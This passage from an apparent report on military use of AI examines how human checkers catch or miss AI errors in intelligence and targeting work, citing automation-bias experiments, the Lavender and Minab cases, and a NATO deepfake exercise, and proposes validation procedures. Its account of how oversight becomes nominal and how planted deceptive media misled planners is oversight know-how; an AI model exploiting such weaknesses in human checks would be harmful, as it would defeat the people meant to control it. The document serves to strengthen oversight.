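5. If a task needs a check that nobody available can make in time, do not use AI for it. The only exception is a defensive system that meets the conditions for approval in advance.

Cognitive demand often decides the fifth step because it determines who is qualified to check the output, but neither demand nor Wharton's comparison of load and impact sets the task's class. Where lives depend on the output, the unit needs a safeguard besides the human check, in line with the advice in MIL-STD-882E.

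The table is for a unit that has tested the tool on each task and has qualified checkers. Target nomination has two rows because Harvey's limit applies to only one way of doing it. No task in the table falls in the monitoring class, which suits work such as formatting leave forms.

| Task | Demand | Harm | Validation class | What the check must include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-flight report, routine details | 2 | Low | A sample checked | Compare one report in ten with the crew's notes and flight data |
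| Post-flight report, faults and sightings | 2 | High | Every output checked | A crew member confirms each entry and adds anything missing |
| Daily intelligence summary, background only | 4 | Medium | Every output checked, while the cost rule favours it | Open the sources of the main claims |
| Daily intelligence summary, used in targeting | 4 | Very high | Every output checked | Open every source, look for omitted reports, and attach the originals |
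| Marking possible launchers | 3 | Very high | Every output checked | Examine each mark against earlier images, and search the unmarked tiles where a missed launcher would do most harm |
| Proposing courses of action, one air strike | 5 | High | Every option that reaches the commander checked | Test fuel, timing, weapons and weather, then have a lawyer review the targets |
| Proposing courses of action, land campaign | 5 | Very high | Every option that reaches the commander checked | As for an air strike, and have planners write at least one plan without the tool |
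| Nominating a target, with evidence that stands without the AI | 4 | Very high | Every output checked | Read the original evidence, confirm its date, and look for contrary reports outside the file |
| Nominating a target, with a language model's statement as the deciding evidence | 4 | Very high | AI not used | None, because the nomination needs other evidence |

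## How often people catch AI errors

The cost rule depends on *d*, the share of errors that a check catches. The values used so far, 60% and 80%, were invented, and measured values are scarce. In the experiments that come closest to measuring *d*, people caught from about a fifth of the AI's errors to two-thirds or more. None of these experiments took place in a working headquarters.

People who check AI output can trust it too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. An analyst makes an *error of commission* by confirming a lorry as a launcher because the software marked it as one, and an *error of omission* by overlooking a launcher because the software left it unmarked. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject machine output that deserves trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026)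 gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser. In 1988 its crew dismissed correct information from the ship's own combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

### Wrong answers from a chatbot

The most direct measurements come from three experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. A total of 1,372 people answered short reasoning questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

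Each question came with a chatbot that participants could choose to consult. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

The first experiment involved 359 people in a laboratory, 121 of whom had no chatbot. The others had one and opened it for just over half of the questions. When they opened it and its answer was wrong, they rejected the answer 20.2% of the time.

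| Situation | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out.

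The participants' higher confidence suggests that most of them never noticed the AI's errors. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* describes the finding as people relying on AI even when they know it is wrong, but the experiments did not show that. The difference matters for a headquarters because the authority to reject an output is enough only if analysts know the output is wrong. If they haven't noticed the error, they need a better way to find it.

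In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. This is encouraging, but they still accepted more than half of the errors. Because the experiment combined payment with feedback, it cannot show which of them helped. Intelligence analysts rarely get feedback that quickly, and sometimes get none.

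Rejecting a wrong answer is easier than finding the right one. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the question wrong 7.1% of the time.

Trained checkers would probably do better than these figures. More than half of the unaided answers were wrong, and people can hardly catch a mistake they would have made themselves. Nobody had told the participants that checking the chatbot was their job. But some military errors are also ones that people would easily make themselves. A reader who already expects launchers at a warehouse is unlikely to question a summary that wrongly places them there.

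### Wrong advice about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, and did this for ten aircraft. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the person could keep or change their own. The recommendations were right or wrong at random. The instructions described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

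The main result was how often people changed their answers, which differs from how often they missed an error because changing was sometimes right. After advice from AI, an estimated 20% of people with the least background in AI changed their answers, compared with 25% of those with a moderate amount and 16% of those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People who had failed every practice question changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

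In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They describe the result as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The cadets had little or no command experience, and the researchers recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers.

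On the easier pictures, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets switched to the AI's answer in 8.3% of the cases where it was wrong, and civilians in 18.2%. Both figures are adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The study's raw figures are lower, at 3.9% and 9.0%, but they include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake.

The cadets probably caught fewer than 92% of the AI's errors. The number of rounds in the analysis suggests that the 92% includes cadets whose first answer was already wrong and agreed with the AI. They had no reason to switch, so they would be counted without having caught anything.

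The practice results allow a rough correction. Cadets got 77% of the practice pictures right. If their first answers in the test were equally good, 77 of every 100 wrong recommendations would have contradicted a correct answer. Cadets would have switched in about 8 of those cases, leaving 69 errors caught. The same calculation gives about 34 for the civilians, who got only 52% of the practice pictures right, little better than tossing a coin. The true figures may be lower because the practice rounds had no time limit.

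The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when they heard that testing had been extensive and 4.6% when it was unfinished, while the civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases. West Point's training may explain this, but the experiment can't prove it because the civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. In this comparison, general background in AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice, which weakens the earlier finding that it matters.

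The cadets' results look much better than the Wharton participants'. One reason may be that the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas the Wharton participants could ask the chatbot before thinking about the question. Neither study tested this explanation.

### When a check makes results worse

A checker who overturns correct outputs can do more harm than good. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, AI performed alone and the two performed together. The table gives the differences as *Hedges' g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that readers can compare studies with different scoring systems.

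| Performance of people and AI together | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that create something open-ended | +0.19 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Marking launchers means choosing from a fixed set of options, while drafting a summary is open-ended. The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since there were only 34 such results, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Even a real gain would show only that people and AI write better text together, not how many invented sentences the people noticed.

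Two tasks from one of the experiments show how a check can help or hurt. When people classified photographs of birds, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and the two together 90%. When they looked for fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone managed 55% and the two together 69%. The results fit a simple equation:

accuracy together = AI accuracy + AI errors corrected − correct answers spoiled

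For every 100 bird photographs, the AI made 27 errors. Accuracy rose by 17 points, so people must have corrected at least 17 of those errors, or 63%. With the hotel reviews, accuracy fell by 4 points, so people introduced four more errors than they corrected for every 100 reviews.

The cost rule leaves out this damage. A fuller version is:

p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × M > c

Here *f* is the share of correct outputs that the checker wrongly rejects or alters, and *M* is the average loss each time that happens. In the earlier background summary example, the check saved 0.48 hours and took 0.25. Suppose the analyst also wrongly rejects or alters 3% of the correct summaries, losing 10 hours each time. This adds a loss of 0.98 × 0.03 × 10 = 0.29 hours, so the check now loses more time than it saves.

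Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives a military example of how human intervention can do harm. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can. She argues that just putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security.

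That is a good argument against careless checking, but it does not justify removing the mandatory checks. These experiments mostly weighted errors equally, while a bombed hospital matters far more to a headquarters than a misread date. The findings do suggest that a checker needs information the tool lacks. The third DASH sprint suggested that the best planning software produces more viable plans than a typical staff. If so, a planner who only repeats its calculations may add little, but one who knows that a bridge collapsed that morning could still prevent a disaster.

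### What makes an error harder to catch

The second Wharton experiment tested the effect of time pressure on 485 people. Some had 30 seconds for each question and the rest had no limit. Both groups followed the chatbot's wrong answers at about the same rate, 72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without. But in the combined results, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time, about 12 percentage points less often than people without it. An officer with 30 seconds may have time to doubt an AI output but not to work out the right answer.

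None of these experiments isolated workload. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often on the harder pictures, but those pictures came last and also hid more of the aircraft. These studies cannot be used to estimate how many more errors an overloaded analyst would miss.

Expertise seems to help when it means skill at the task itself. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, such as experts and members of the public, but whether people could outperform the AI made a large difference. In the first Wharton experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers. People who trusted AI more followed more of them, and the odds of following one were about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. Senior rank is therefore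 weak evidence that someone will be good at checking AI answers.

The rarity of AI errors probably matters more in a headquarters than it did in the laboratory. The AI was wrong about half the time in the Wharton and aircraft experiments, while a good summarising tool might make a serious error once in fifty documents. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

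Research on visual search suggests the same. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

A better AI tool can therefore make its checkers worse at catching errors, though fewer errors may go uncaught overall. If checkers missed AI errors at those same rates, they would miss 350 errors in 10,000 outputs from a tool that was wrong half the time, and 30 from a tool that was wrong 1% of the time. But a unit that measured its catch rate while errors were common would overestimate it once errors became rare.

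Explanations help less than one might expect. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither an explanation nor a displayed confidence level significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding sometimes encouraged misplaced trust. All of the chatbot's answers in the Wharton experiments came with a rationale, so those experiments cannot show how much the rationale contributed. An explanation is more useful when it names a source report the analyst can open, because one that only sounds reasonable gives the analyst another reason to agree.

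Long-term use of AI may also change the people who check its output. Washington Technology reports on a 2026 Air Force Research Laboratory paper which argues that wide use of language models makes people's thinking more alike. Co-author Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist, told the outlet that this could discourage experienced analysts from using the intuitive methods that find rare exceptions. The paper does not report how often people catch AI errors, but if it is right, two analysts who have used the same model for a year may be less independent of each other than they appear.

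### A fabricated video in a NATO experiment

Experienced officers can also trust the wrong source even when they have accurate reports. In late 2025, NATO's Allied Command Transformation and NATO's communications agency ran an experiment on how AI-generated content affects operational planning. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* relays an account by Reality Defender, the company that made the false material.

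The planners received accurate situation reports and trusted analytical tools, along with hostile AI tools and a fabricated news video. According to the company, the planners repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favour of the video and ordered military action against a fictional region called Valkenvania.

Reality Defender sells software that detects fabricated media, and it concluded that armed forces urgently need such software throughout their operations. Its account omits the number of planners, how many of them believed the video, and what a comparison group decided without seeing it. The planners might have attacked anyway. The experiment also tested deliberate deception by an enemy, not an error by a unit's own tool. The experiment is a reason to worry about vivid evidence under time pressure, but it cannot provide a value for *d*.

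### Lavender and the 20-second approvals

The most widely quoted figure from a real war concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The outlets reported that Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also reported that the army knew that about 10% of the marks were wrong.

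The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions in international law and Israeli directives.

Both sides therefore agree that Lavender exists and has a role in the targeting process. The 20-second approvals and the 10% error rate remain allegations by anonymous officers. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept.

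Those explanations involve different parts of the cost rule. A commander who accepts low-confidence marks raises *p*, the share that are wrong, while an officer who hurries lowers *d*. Both could happen at once. If officers checked only whether the target was a man, they would have caught some wrongly marked women but none of the wrongly marked men. No public record shows how many errors they caught, and the number can't be worked out from approval times alone.

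### What is known about Minab

No published official finding establishes what part AI played, if any, in the American strike on the school in Minab. In March 2026, about 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to the Pentagon about it. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that they asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. The National's *US Democrats demand answers to Iran primary school bombing* (2026) adds that 46 Democratic senators sent a separate letter demanding a swift investigation.

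Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed the same week that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. He was describing the war as a whole, not this target.

At a House committee hearing in May, Cooper declined to accept responsibility, saying that an investigation led by an outside organisation was nearing its end (Anadolu, *US lawmakers press CENTCOM chief on deadly Iran school strike*). He also said that his staff had reviewed 39 reported incidents at schools and had matched only the one in Minab to an American strike. Lawmakers were still demanding the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

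At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning is consistent with the experiments, but it concerns a general danger and is not an official finding about the strike. On 8 October, House members wrote in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026) that the Pentagon had neither publicly accepted responsibility nor released its findings. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still proposing questions for defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians, in *Questions for Congress*.

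| Claim about Minab | Status |
|---|---|
| A strike hit the school and killed many children | Established, although reported totals range from at least 168 dead to about 175 |
| American forces carried it out | Reported as the preliminary finding of a US inquiry; the Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| American forces used AI tools in the war | Confirmed by Central Command |
| An AI tool identified the school as a target | Not established |
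| A person checked the target against current evidence | Not established |

Minab therefore can't yet count as a case of people failing to catch an AI error, because nobody has shown publicly that AI made one. If the outdated database entry was the cause, people failed to catch a human error.

The October letter also describes cuts to staff who might catch either kind. Central Command's staff for preventing and responding to civilian harm had reportedly fallen from more than ten to one full-time post, and a Pentagon centre that supports this work from over thirty people to seven. The programme was partly meant to identify where schools and other civilian buildings are. The letter does not claim that these cuts caused the strike.

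### From the laboratory to a headquarters

The experiments are good evidence that people often accept wrong AI outputs, and that better conditions can reduce the problem. Their percentages are a much weaker guide to what happens in a headquarters, because some of its differences from a laboratory raise the catch rate and others lower it. The last column below is a judgement, since no study has measured all of these effects together.

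| In the experiments | In a headquarters | Likely effect on the share caught |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was wrong about half the time | Serious errors may be rare | Lower |
| The evidence was on the screen | It may be spread over 200 reports | Lower |
| Sessions were short | Analysts use a tool for months and get used to it | Probably lower |
| The Wharton questions had tempting wrong answers | Some errors are obvious to a specialist | Higher |
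| Little depended on the answer | Lives may depend on it | Higher, if there is time to check |
| People worked alone | Several people may review an output | Higher, if they use different evidence |

The largest gap in the evidence concerns errors of omission. The Wharton and aircraft experiments tested whether people would reject a wrong answer they were shown, not whether they would notice a missing report or an unmarked launcher. A unit should therefore not use the catch rate for false statements to estimate how often people will notice omissions.

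When a check is optional, the catch rate can determine whether it is worth doing. Checking a background summary, for example, is worthwhile only if it catches more than about 31% of the serious errors. The Wharton participants would have fallen short of that threshold under ordinary conditions and exceeded it when given payment and feedback. A unit that relied on either figure could easily make the wrong decision, so it needs to measure the catch rate of its own analysts, working on its own documents at their normal pace.

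## Organising the human check and revising the classification

A headquarters can measure how many errors its analysts catch only after it has settled what the check involves. For each task that needs human validation, it should write down who checks, what evidence they use, how long they have, and what happens if they refuse. For marks on satellite images, the entry might read:

- *Checker:* a named imagery analyst who knows this kind of terrain and does not report to the targeting cell.
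- *Evidence:* the original image at full resolution, earlier images of the same place, and a radar image if there is one.
- *Time:* three minutes for each flag.
- *Refusal:* a rejected flag goes no further. An officer who wants to restore it must produce new evidence and sign for the decision.

The entry names other images because an analyst who sees only the cropped picture the software marked is unlikely to have more information than the software had. It also keeps the analyst outside the targeting cell, because people who need targets may press for quick approval.

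Rejecting a flag should also take no more effort than approving it. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a ten-line form, a tired analyst with 200 flags left will approve some doubtful ones. A "cannot tell" button would help, since an analyst who can only approve or reject will approve some flags they are unsure about.

### How many analysts the launcher check needs

The launcher software in the earlier example flagged 293 of 10,000 image tiles. Suppose it does so every day, and an analyst can check carefully for six hours in a shift.

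- 293 flags × 3 minutes = 879 minutes, or about 14.7 hours
- 14.7 hours / 6 hours = about 2.4 analysts

The unit therefore needs roughly two and a half analysts just to check the flags. Searching 400 of the unflagged tiles for missed launchers, at 30 seconds each, would add 3.3 hours of work and bring the total to three analysts. If each analyst works 220 days a year, keeping three on duty every day takes about five posts.

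A daily total also doesn't show how many analysts are needed in the busiest hour. Launchers move, so the targeting cell wants its list within about an hour of the satellite pass. If all 293 flags arrive together, checking them in that hour would take 15 analysts. Three analysts could check only 60, so they should start with the flags where a launcher would be most dangerous, and the rest should wait.

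Now suppose the unit has two and a half analysts and the commander doubles the area under watch. The analysts have 15 hours a day, enough for 300 flags, but now receive 586. If they spend three minutes on each flag, they leave 286 unchecked every day. If they try to check them all, each flag gets about a minute and a half. The analysts will probably hurry, because a growing backlog is visible and someone will complain, while hurried checks look like good work.

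The catch rates below are invented.

| | Normal day | Flags double, staff do not |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 293 | 586 |
| Time for each flag | 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| False flags | 198 | 396 |
| Share of false flags caught | 90% | 70% |
| False flags that reach the targeting cell | 20 | 119 |

On these figures, twice as many flags lead to six times as many errors. The commander could add analysts, watch a smaller area, or accept a shorter list of checked marks. Raising the software's threshold would also reduce the work, but it would hide some real launchers, so the commander should make that choice openly.

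### NATO's draft requirements for human control

A buyer can write the three minutes into the contract. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes four years of work by a NATO research group on how people keep control of military AI. Under the group's working description, people have control when they can make informed choices in time to bring about an effect they want or prevent one they don't.

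The research divides control into six dimensions, each of which a system can support to varying degrees. The questions in the second column apply these dimensions to the launcher check.

| Dimension | Question about the launcher check |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Can the analyst reject a flag, or only move it down the list? |
| Ability to affect the system | Can the analyst switch off flags for a lorry park that the software keeps marking? |
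| Time | Does each flag get three minutes on a busy day? |
| Understanding of the situation | Does the analyst know that a construction site has opened nearby? |
| Understanding of the system | Does the analyst know that the developers trained it on desert images? |
| Ability to predict the system | Can the analyst say what the software will do after snowfall? |

The group also drafted a system requirement for each dimension. One is that the system shall provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, decide and act. The brackets mark a placeholder, which each project has to replace with something it can measure and then test with users. For the launcher software, the requirement might become "three minutes for each flag when 300 arrive in a day".

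This is the most practical published starting point for specifying a human check, but the drafts are examples rather than a NATO standard, and the buyer still has to make the hardest decision. If a contract copies "sufficient time" without giving a number, the unit can't test whether the requirement has been met.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One simple remedy is to make the checker commit to an answer before the software shows its own. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people in Spain. Each person read three criminal cases with witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt correctly in the first two cases and wrongly in the third. Half the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and the other half judged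 it afterwards.

In the third case, 66.2% of the people who had not yet seen the wrong rating judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. The advantage of judging first shrank after the researchers showed the first group the wrong rating and asked whether they wanted to confirm or change it. Only 43.2% of them then gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group on the same question, and this gap could be due to chance.

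Judging first therefore led people to better answers, but many then abandoned them. It was also a disadvantage when the AI was right. Among people who saw the AI's rating first, 63.2% judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged without it. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, people who had not yet seen the AI's wrong ratings again judged more accurately than those who had.

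The participants were members of the public judging invented crimes, so the percentages are weak evidence about imagery analysts. The pattern still suggests that headquarters should save the first answer and not let the same person overwrite it unnoticed. An analyst who changes "lorry" to "launcher" after seeing the software's label should have to point to the feature in the image that justifies the change. If there isn't one, a colleague should decide.

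To support this, the software would need to show flagged tiles without their labels, mixed with a few unflagged ones. For an intelligence summary, the analyst could skim the day's reports and write down the three most important points before opening the AI's version. That takes longer, but it is one of the few checks that might reveal a missing report.

### Sources beside claims, and a second reader

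Putting the source beside each claim mainly saves time. If an analyst needs two minutes to find the report behind each sentence of a 40-sentence summary, checking them all takes 80 minutes. Showing the relevant passage next to each sentence cuts this to about 13 minutes, if each passage takes 20 seconds to read. The screen should show the passage itself, because a language model can cite a real report that does not support its claim. It should also list the reports that no sentence cites, since an important omission is likely to be among them.

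There is little direct evidence for this remedy, because Ahuja only calculated how much review such features might save. The case for providing sources rests mostly on how much an analyst can check in the time available. In 15 minutes, an analyst can open 40 linked passages but not 40 unlinked reports.

A second analyst adds less to a check when both analysts are likely to miss the same errors. If each catches 60% of errors independently, together they catch 1 − 0.4², or 84%. But suppose that 30 of every 100 errors would fool anyone who used the same evidence, and that each analyst independently catches 60 of the other 70. Together they would catch about 69, only nine more than one analyst alone.

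Pairs who work side by side may add even less. In 2000 the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The crews were just as likely to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss events that the automation failed to report. A second reader should therefore work separately, without seeing the first reader's decision, and preferably with different evidence, such as a radar image.

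Reading everything twice would also double the staffing. For launchers, the second analyst could read the flags that the first one approved, mixed with a few rejected ones so that the list doesn't reveal the first analyst's decisions. If the first analyst approved 135 flags and the unit added 30 rejected ones, the second reading would take a little over eight hours instead of 14.7. A full second reading is most justified for target nominations, which are fewer and more dangerous.

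### Planting known errors

To learn what share of errors its checkers catch, a unit can plant some errors and count. Airport security services have done this for years with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether they noticed. A version for launcher marks could work like this:

1. Collect flags that the software got wrong in the past, such as crane lorries that a later image identified.
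2. Add about two of them to the analysts' work each day, with nothing to distinguish them from live flags.
3. Remove every planted flag automatically before the list goes to the targeting cell, whatever the analyst decided, and tell the analyst the result.
4. After a month, work out the share that the analysts rejected.

The third step has to be reliable, because a planted launcher that got into a target file could get someone killed. For target nominations, the unit should run the test on a separate training system.

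Suppose that analysts reject 40 of 50 planted flags. Their catch rate is 80%, although with only 50 trials the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. The unit can then estimate how many real errors got through:

real errors = errors rejected / share caught

If the analysts rejected 158 live flags in a day, there were probably about 158 / 0.8 = 198 false ones, and about 40 reached the targeting cell. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the number that reached the cell could be anywhere from 20 to nearly 80. The estimate assumes that the analysts rejected no real launchers and that the planted errors were as hard to spot as the live ones. The first assumption is easy to test by planting some confirmed launchers as well.

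Omissions need a separate test. The unit can hide the flag on an old image with a known launcher, put the image among the unflagged tiles, and see whether the analyst finds the launcher. It can also remove an important sentence from an old summary and ask the checker what is missing.

The results could be better than the laboratory figures suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers who had no stake in the tasks or knowledge of them. Where specialists did work that resembled their own jobs, the studies found much weaker bias or none. Thirteen studies are too few to settle the question, and specialists can still be overworked, but these findings give a unit another reason to test its own people.

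Planting errors may also improve the check. Wolfe's group had earlier found that people are more likely to miss objects that rarely appear. In 2007 the group reported that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped searchers stay alert when targets became rare again. If planted errors have this effect on analysts, the measured catch rate will hold only while the planting continues.

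### Training people on the tool's failures

Examples of how a particular tool goes wrong are more useful to a checker than general lessons about AI. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes a drone that can finish an attack on its own after jamming cuts the link to its operator. The operator needs to know whether dust clouds confuse the drone, and whether it will look for the same vehicle or a different one if it loses track of its target. In this example, the AI cannot tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones because both sides use similar equipment. An operator who doesn't know that might switch on the autonomous mode too close to her own troops.

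For the launcher software, the equivalent lesson would be an afternoon spent studying a hundred of its past errors, including missed launchers. Skitka's experiment offers some support for this. Training about automation bias led people to follow fewer wrong instructions, but it did not reduce the number of unreported events they missed. Searching unflagged tiles therefore needs separate practice time.

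Training can also make people too suspicious. Kahn and colleagues found that the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but failed to take up correct advice about as often (in 44.4% of rounds, against 45.1% for civilians). Those percentages probably overstate distrust, because they appear to include people who had already given the right answer. The researchers still seem right to conclude that reducing one kind of mistake does not automatically reduce the other. Training examples should include plenty of correct outputs, and instructors should mark down trainees who reject them.

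### What would make a medic delegate triage

These remedies all help people question an AI. A British and American research programme has studied what would make people hand a decision over to an AI. In October 2025, Dstl and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran trials with medics in Colchester and at Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes simulated disasters with many casualties and no single correct order of treatment.

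The researchers first recorded each participant's priorities, in desktop exercises and then in virtual reality. They measured, for example, whether a medic would treat a victim before an injured attacker, and whether a medic would favour someone from a similar military background when the injuries were comparable. AI then imitated a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not, and the participant decided whether to delegate to it. Nobody told the participants until after the exercise that they were dealing with AI.

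Dstl gave no results when it published its account in March 2026, but the American side of the programme has reported some. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues analysed responses from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. When participants had to choose between an AI tuned to priorities like their own and an untuned one, those willing to delegate picked the tuned version 85% of the time. The link between similarity and trust ratings was much weaker, with a correlation of about 0.2.

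Neither figure shows that the AI made good decisions. Turek (2024), writing for DARPA, defines trust in the programme as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. DARPA (2022) planned from the start to ask triage professionals which decision-maker they would delegate to, without telling them which was human. This is a fair way to study trust, particularly where experts disagree about the right answer. But a medic may like an AI's choices because it shares the medic's blind spots, and that medic would probably be worse at checking it.

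The law also limits which preferences an AI should copy. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers receive treatment. An AI that imitated a medic's preference for his own unit could apply an unlawful choice to hundreds of casualties. A headquarters should therefore not relax the check on triage just because medics say they trust the tool. The trials may be more useful for choosing which tool to offer medics.

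### Signs that a check has become a formality

Boardman and McNeish describe a risk that diplomats call "nominal human control", in which a person is present mainly to satisfy a policy. That person lacks the time, understanding or power to change anything, and may end up taking the blame. A human check can become nominal gradually, and each sign of this also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
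|---|---|---|
| Analysts approve nearly everything | The tool is rarely wrong | Compare approvals with the measured error rate |
| Review times shrink | Analysts have become quicker | See whether they still catch planted errors |
| Analysts miss more planted errors | The planted errors have become harder | Give the same ones to a fresh analyst |
| Nobody opens the sources | Analysts have already read them | Ask for the evidence behind ten recent approvals |
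| Approvals arrive in batches at the end of a shift | The software saves them that way | Sit with an analyst for a shift |
| Rejections stop after an officer overrules one | The tool has improved | Ask the analysts in private |

No approval rate is suspicious for every task. If a summarising tool makes a serious error in 2% of its summaries, analysts should approve about 98% of them. But only 32% of the launcher software's flags are correct, so even a 60% approval rate would mean that at least 81 false flags were getting through each day.

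Agudo and colleagues cite the prisons of Catalonia, where officials use software called RisCanvi to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. The officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, yet only 18% of the inmates it rated as high risk went on to reoffend. The 18% figure doesn't measure the software's overall accuracy, because it covers only the high-risk ratings, and the software may have been right about most of the others. A high-risk rating is also not necessarily wrong if the inmate doesn't reoffend. Still, the case shows why reviewers need to know the tool's error rate, which the software's screens did not give the officials.

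The way a headquarters displays a completed check can hide from everyone else how rushed it was. Scherrenburg, in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, notes that when every part of a military system shows a green signal, the system often acts without further human input. If a three-second approval and a three-minute examination both turn the light green, the next user can't tell them apart. It would be better to display the checker's name, the evidence they opened and the time they took.

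Those timings should not become a target. If a commander ranks analysts by minutes per flag, some will leave the image open without examining it to increase their recorded time.

### When to classify a task again

A classification describes one version of a tool, used in one place for one purpose. If the version, place or purpose changes, some of the old evidence may no longer apply.

| Change | What may be out of date | What to do first |
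|---|---|---|
| New model version | Error rate and known failures | Rerun stored test cases and brief the checkers |
| New theatre | Base rate, terrain and camouflage | Test on local images |
| New sensor | Calibration and thresholds | Test on new images with known answers |
| New user of the output | Harm rating | Follow the output to the last decision it could influence |
| Faster tempo | Time for each check | Redo the staffing sum |
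| Incident or near miss | Possibly everything | Stop the affected use and find which rating was wrong |

A new model version is the easiest change to overlook, because a supplier may replace the model behind an online service without changing what users see on the screen. The European Defence Agency warns that newer versions may behave differently and that operators have to adjust their expectations through training. Contracts should require notice of every update and let the unit keep the old version until it has tested the new one. Otherwise each update would take the launcher software out of service, because the rule limits high-harm tools with unmeasured error rates to trials.

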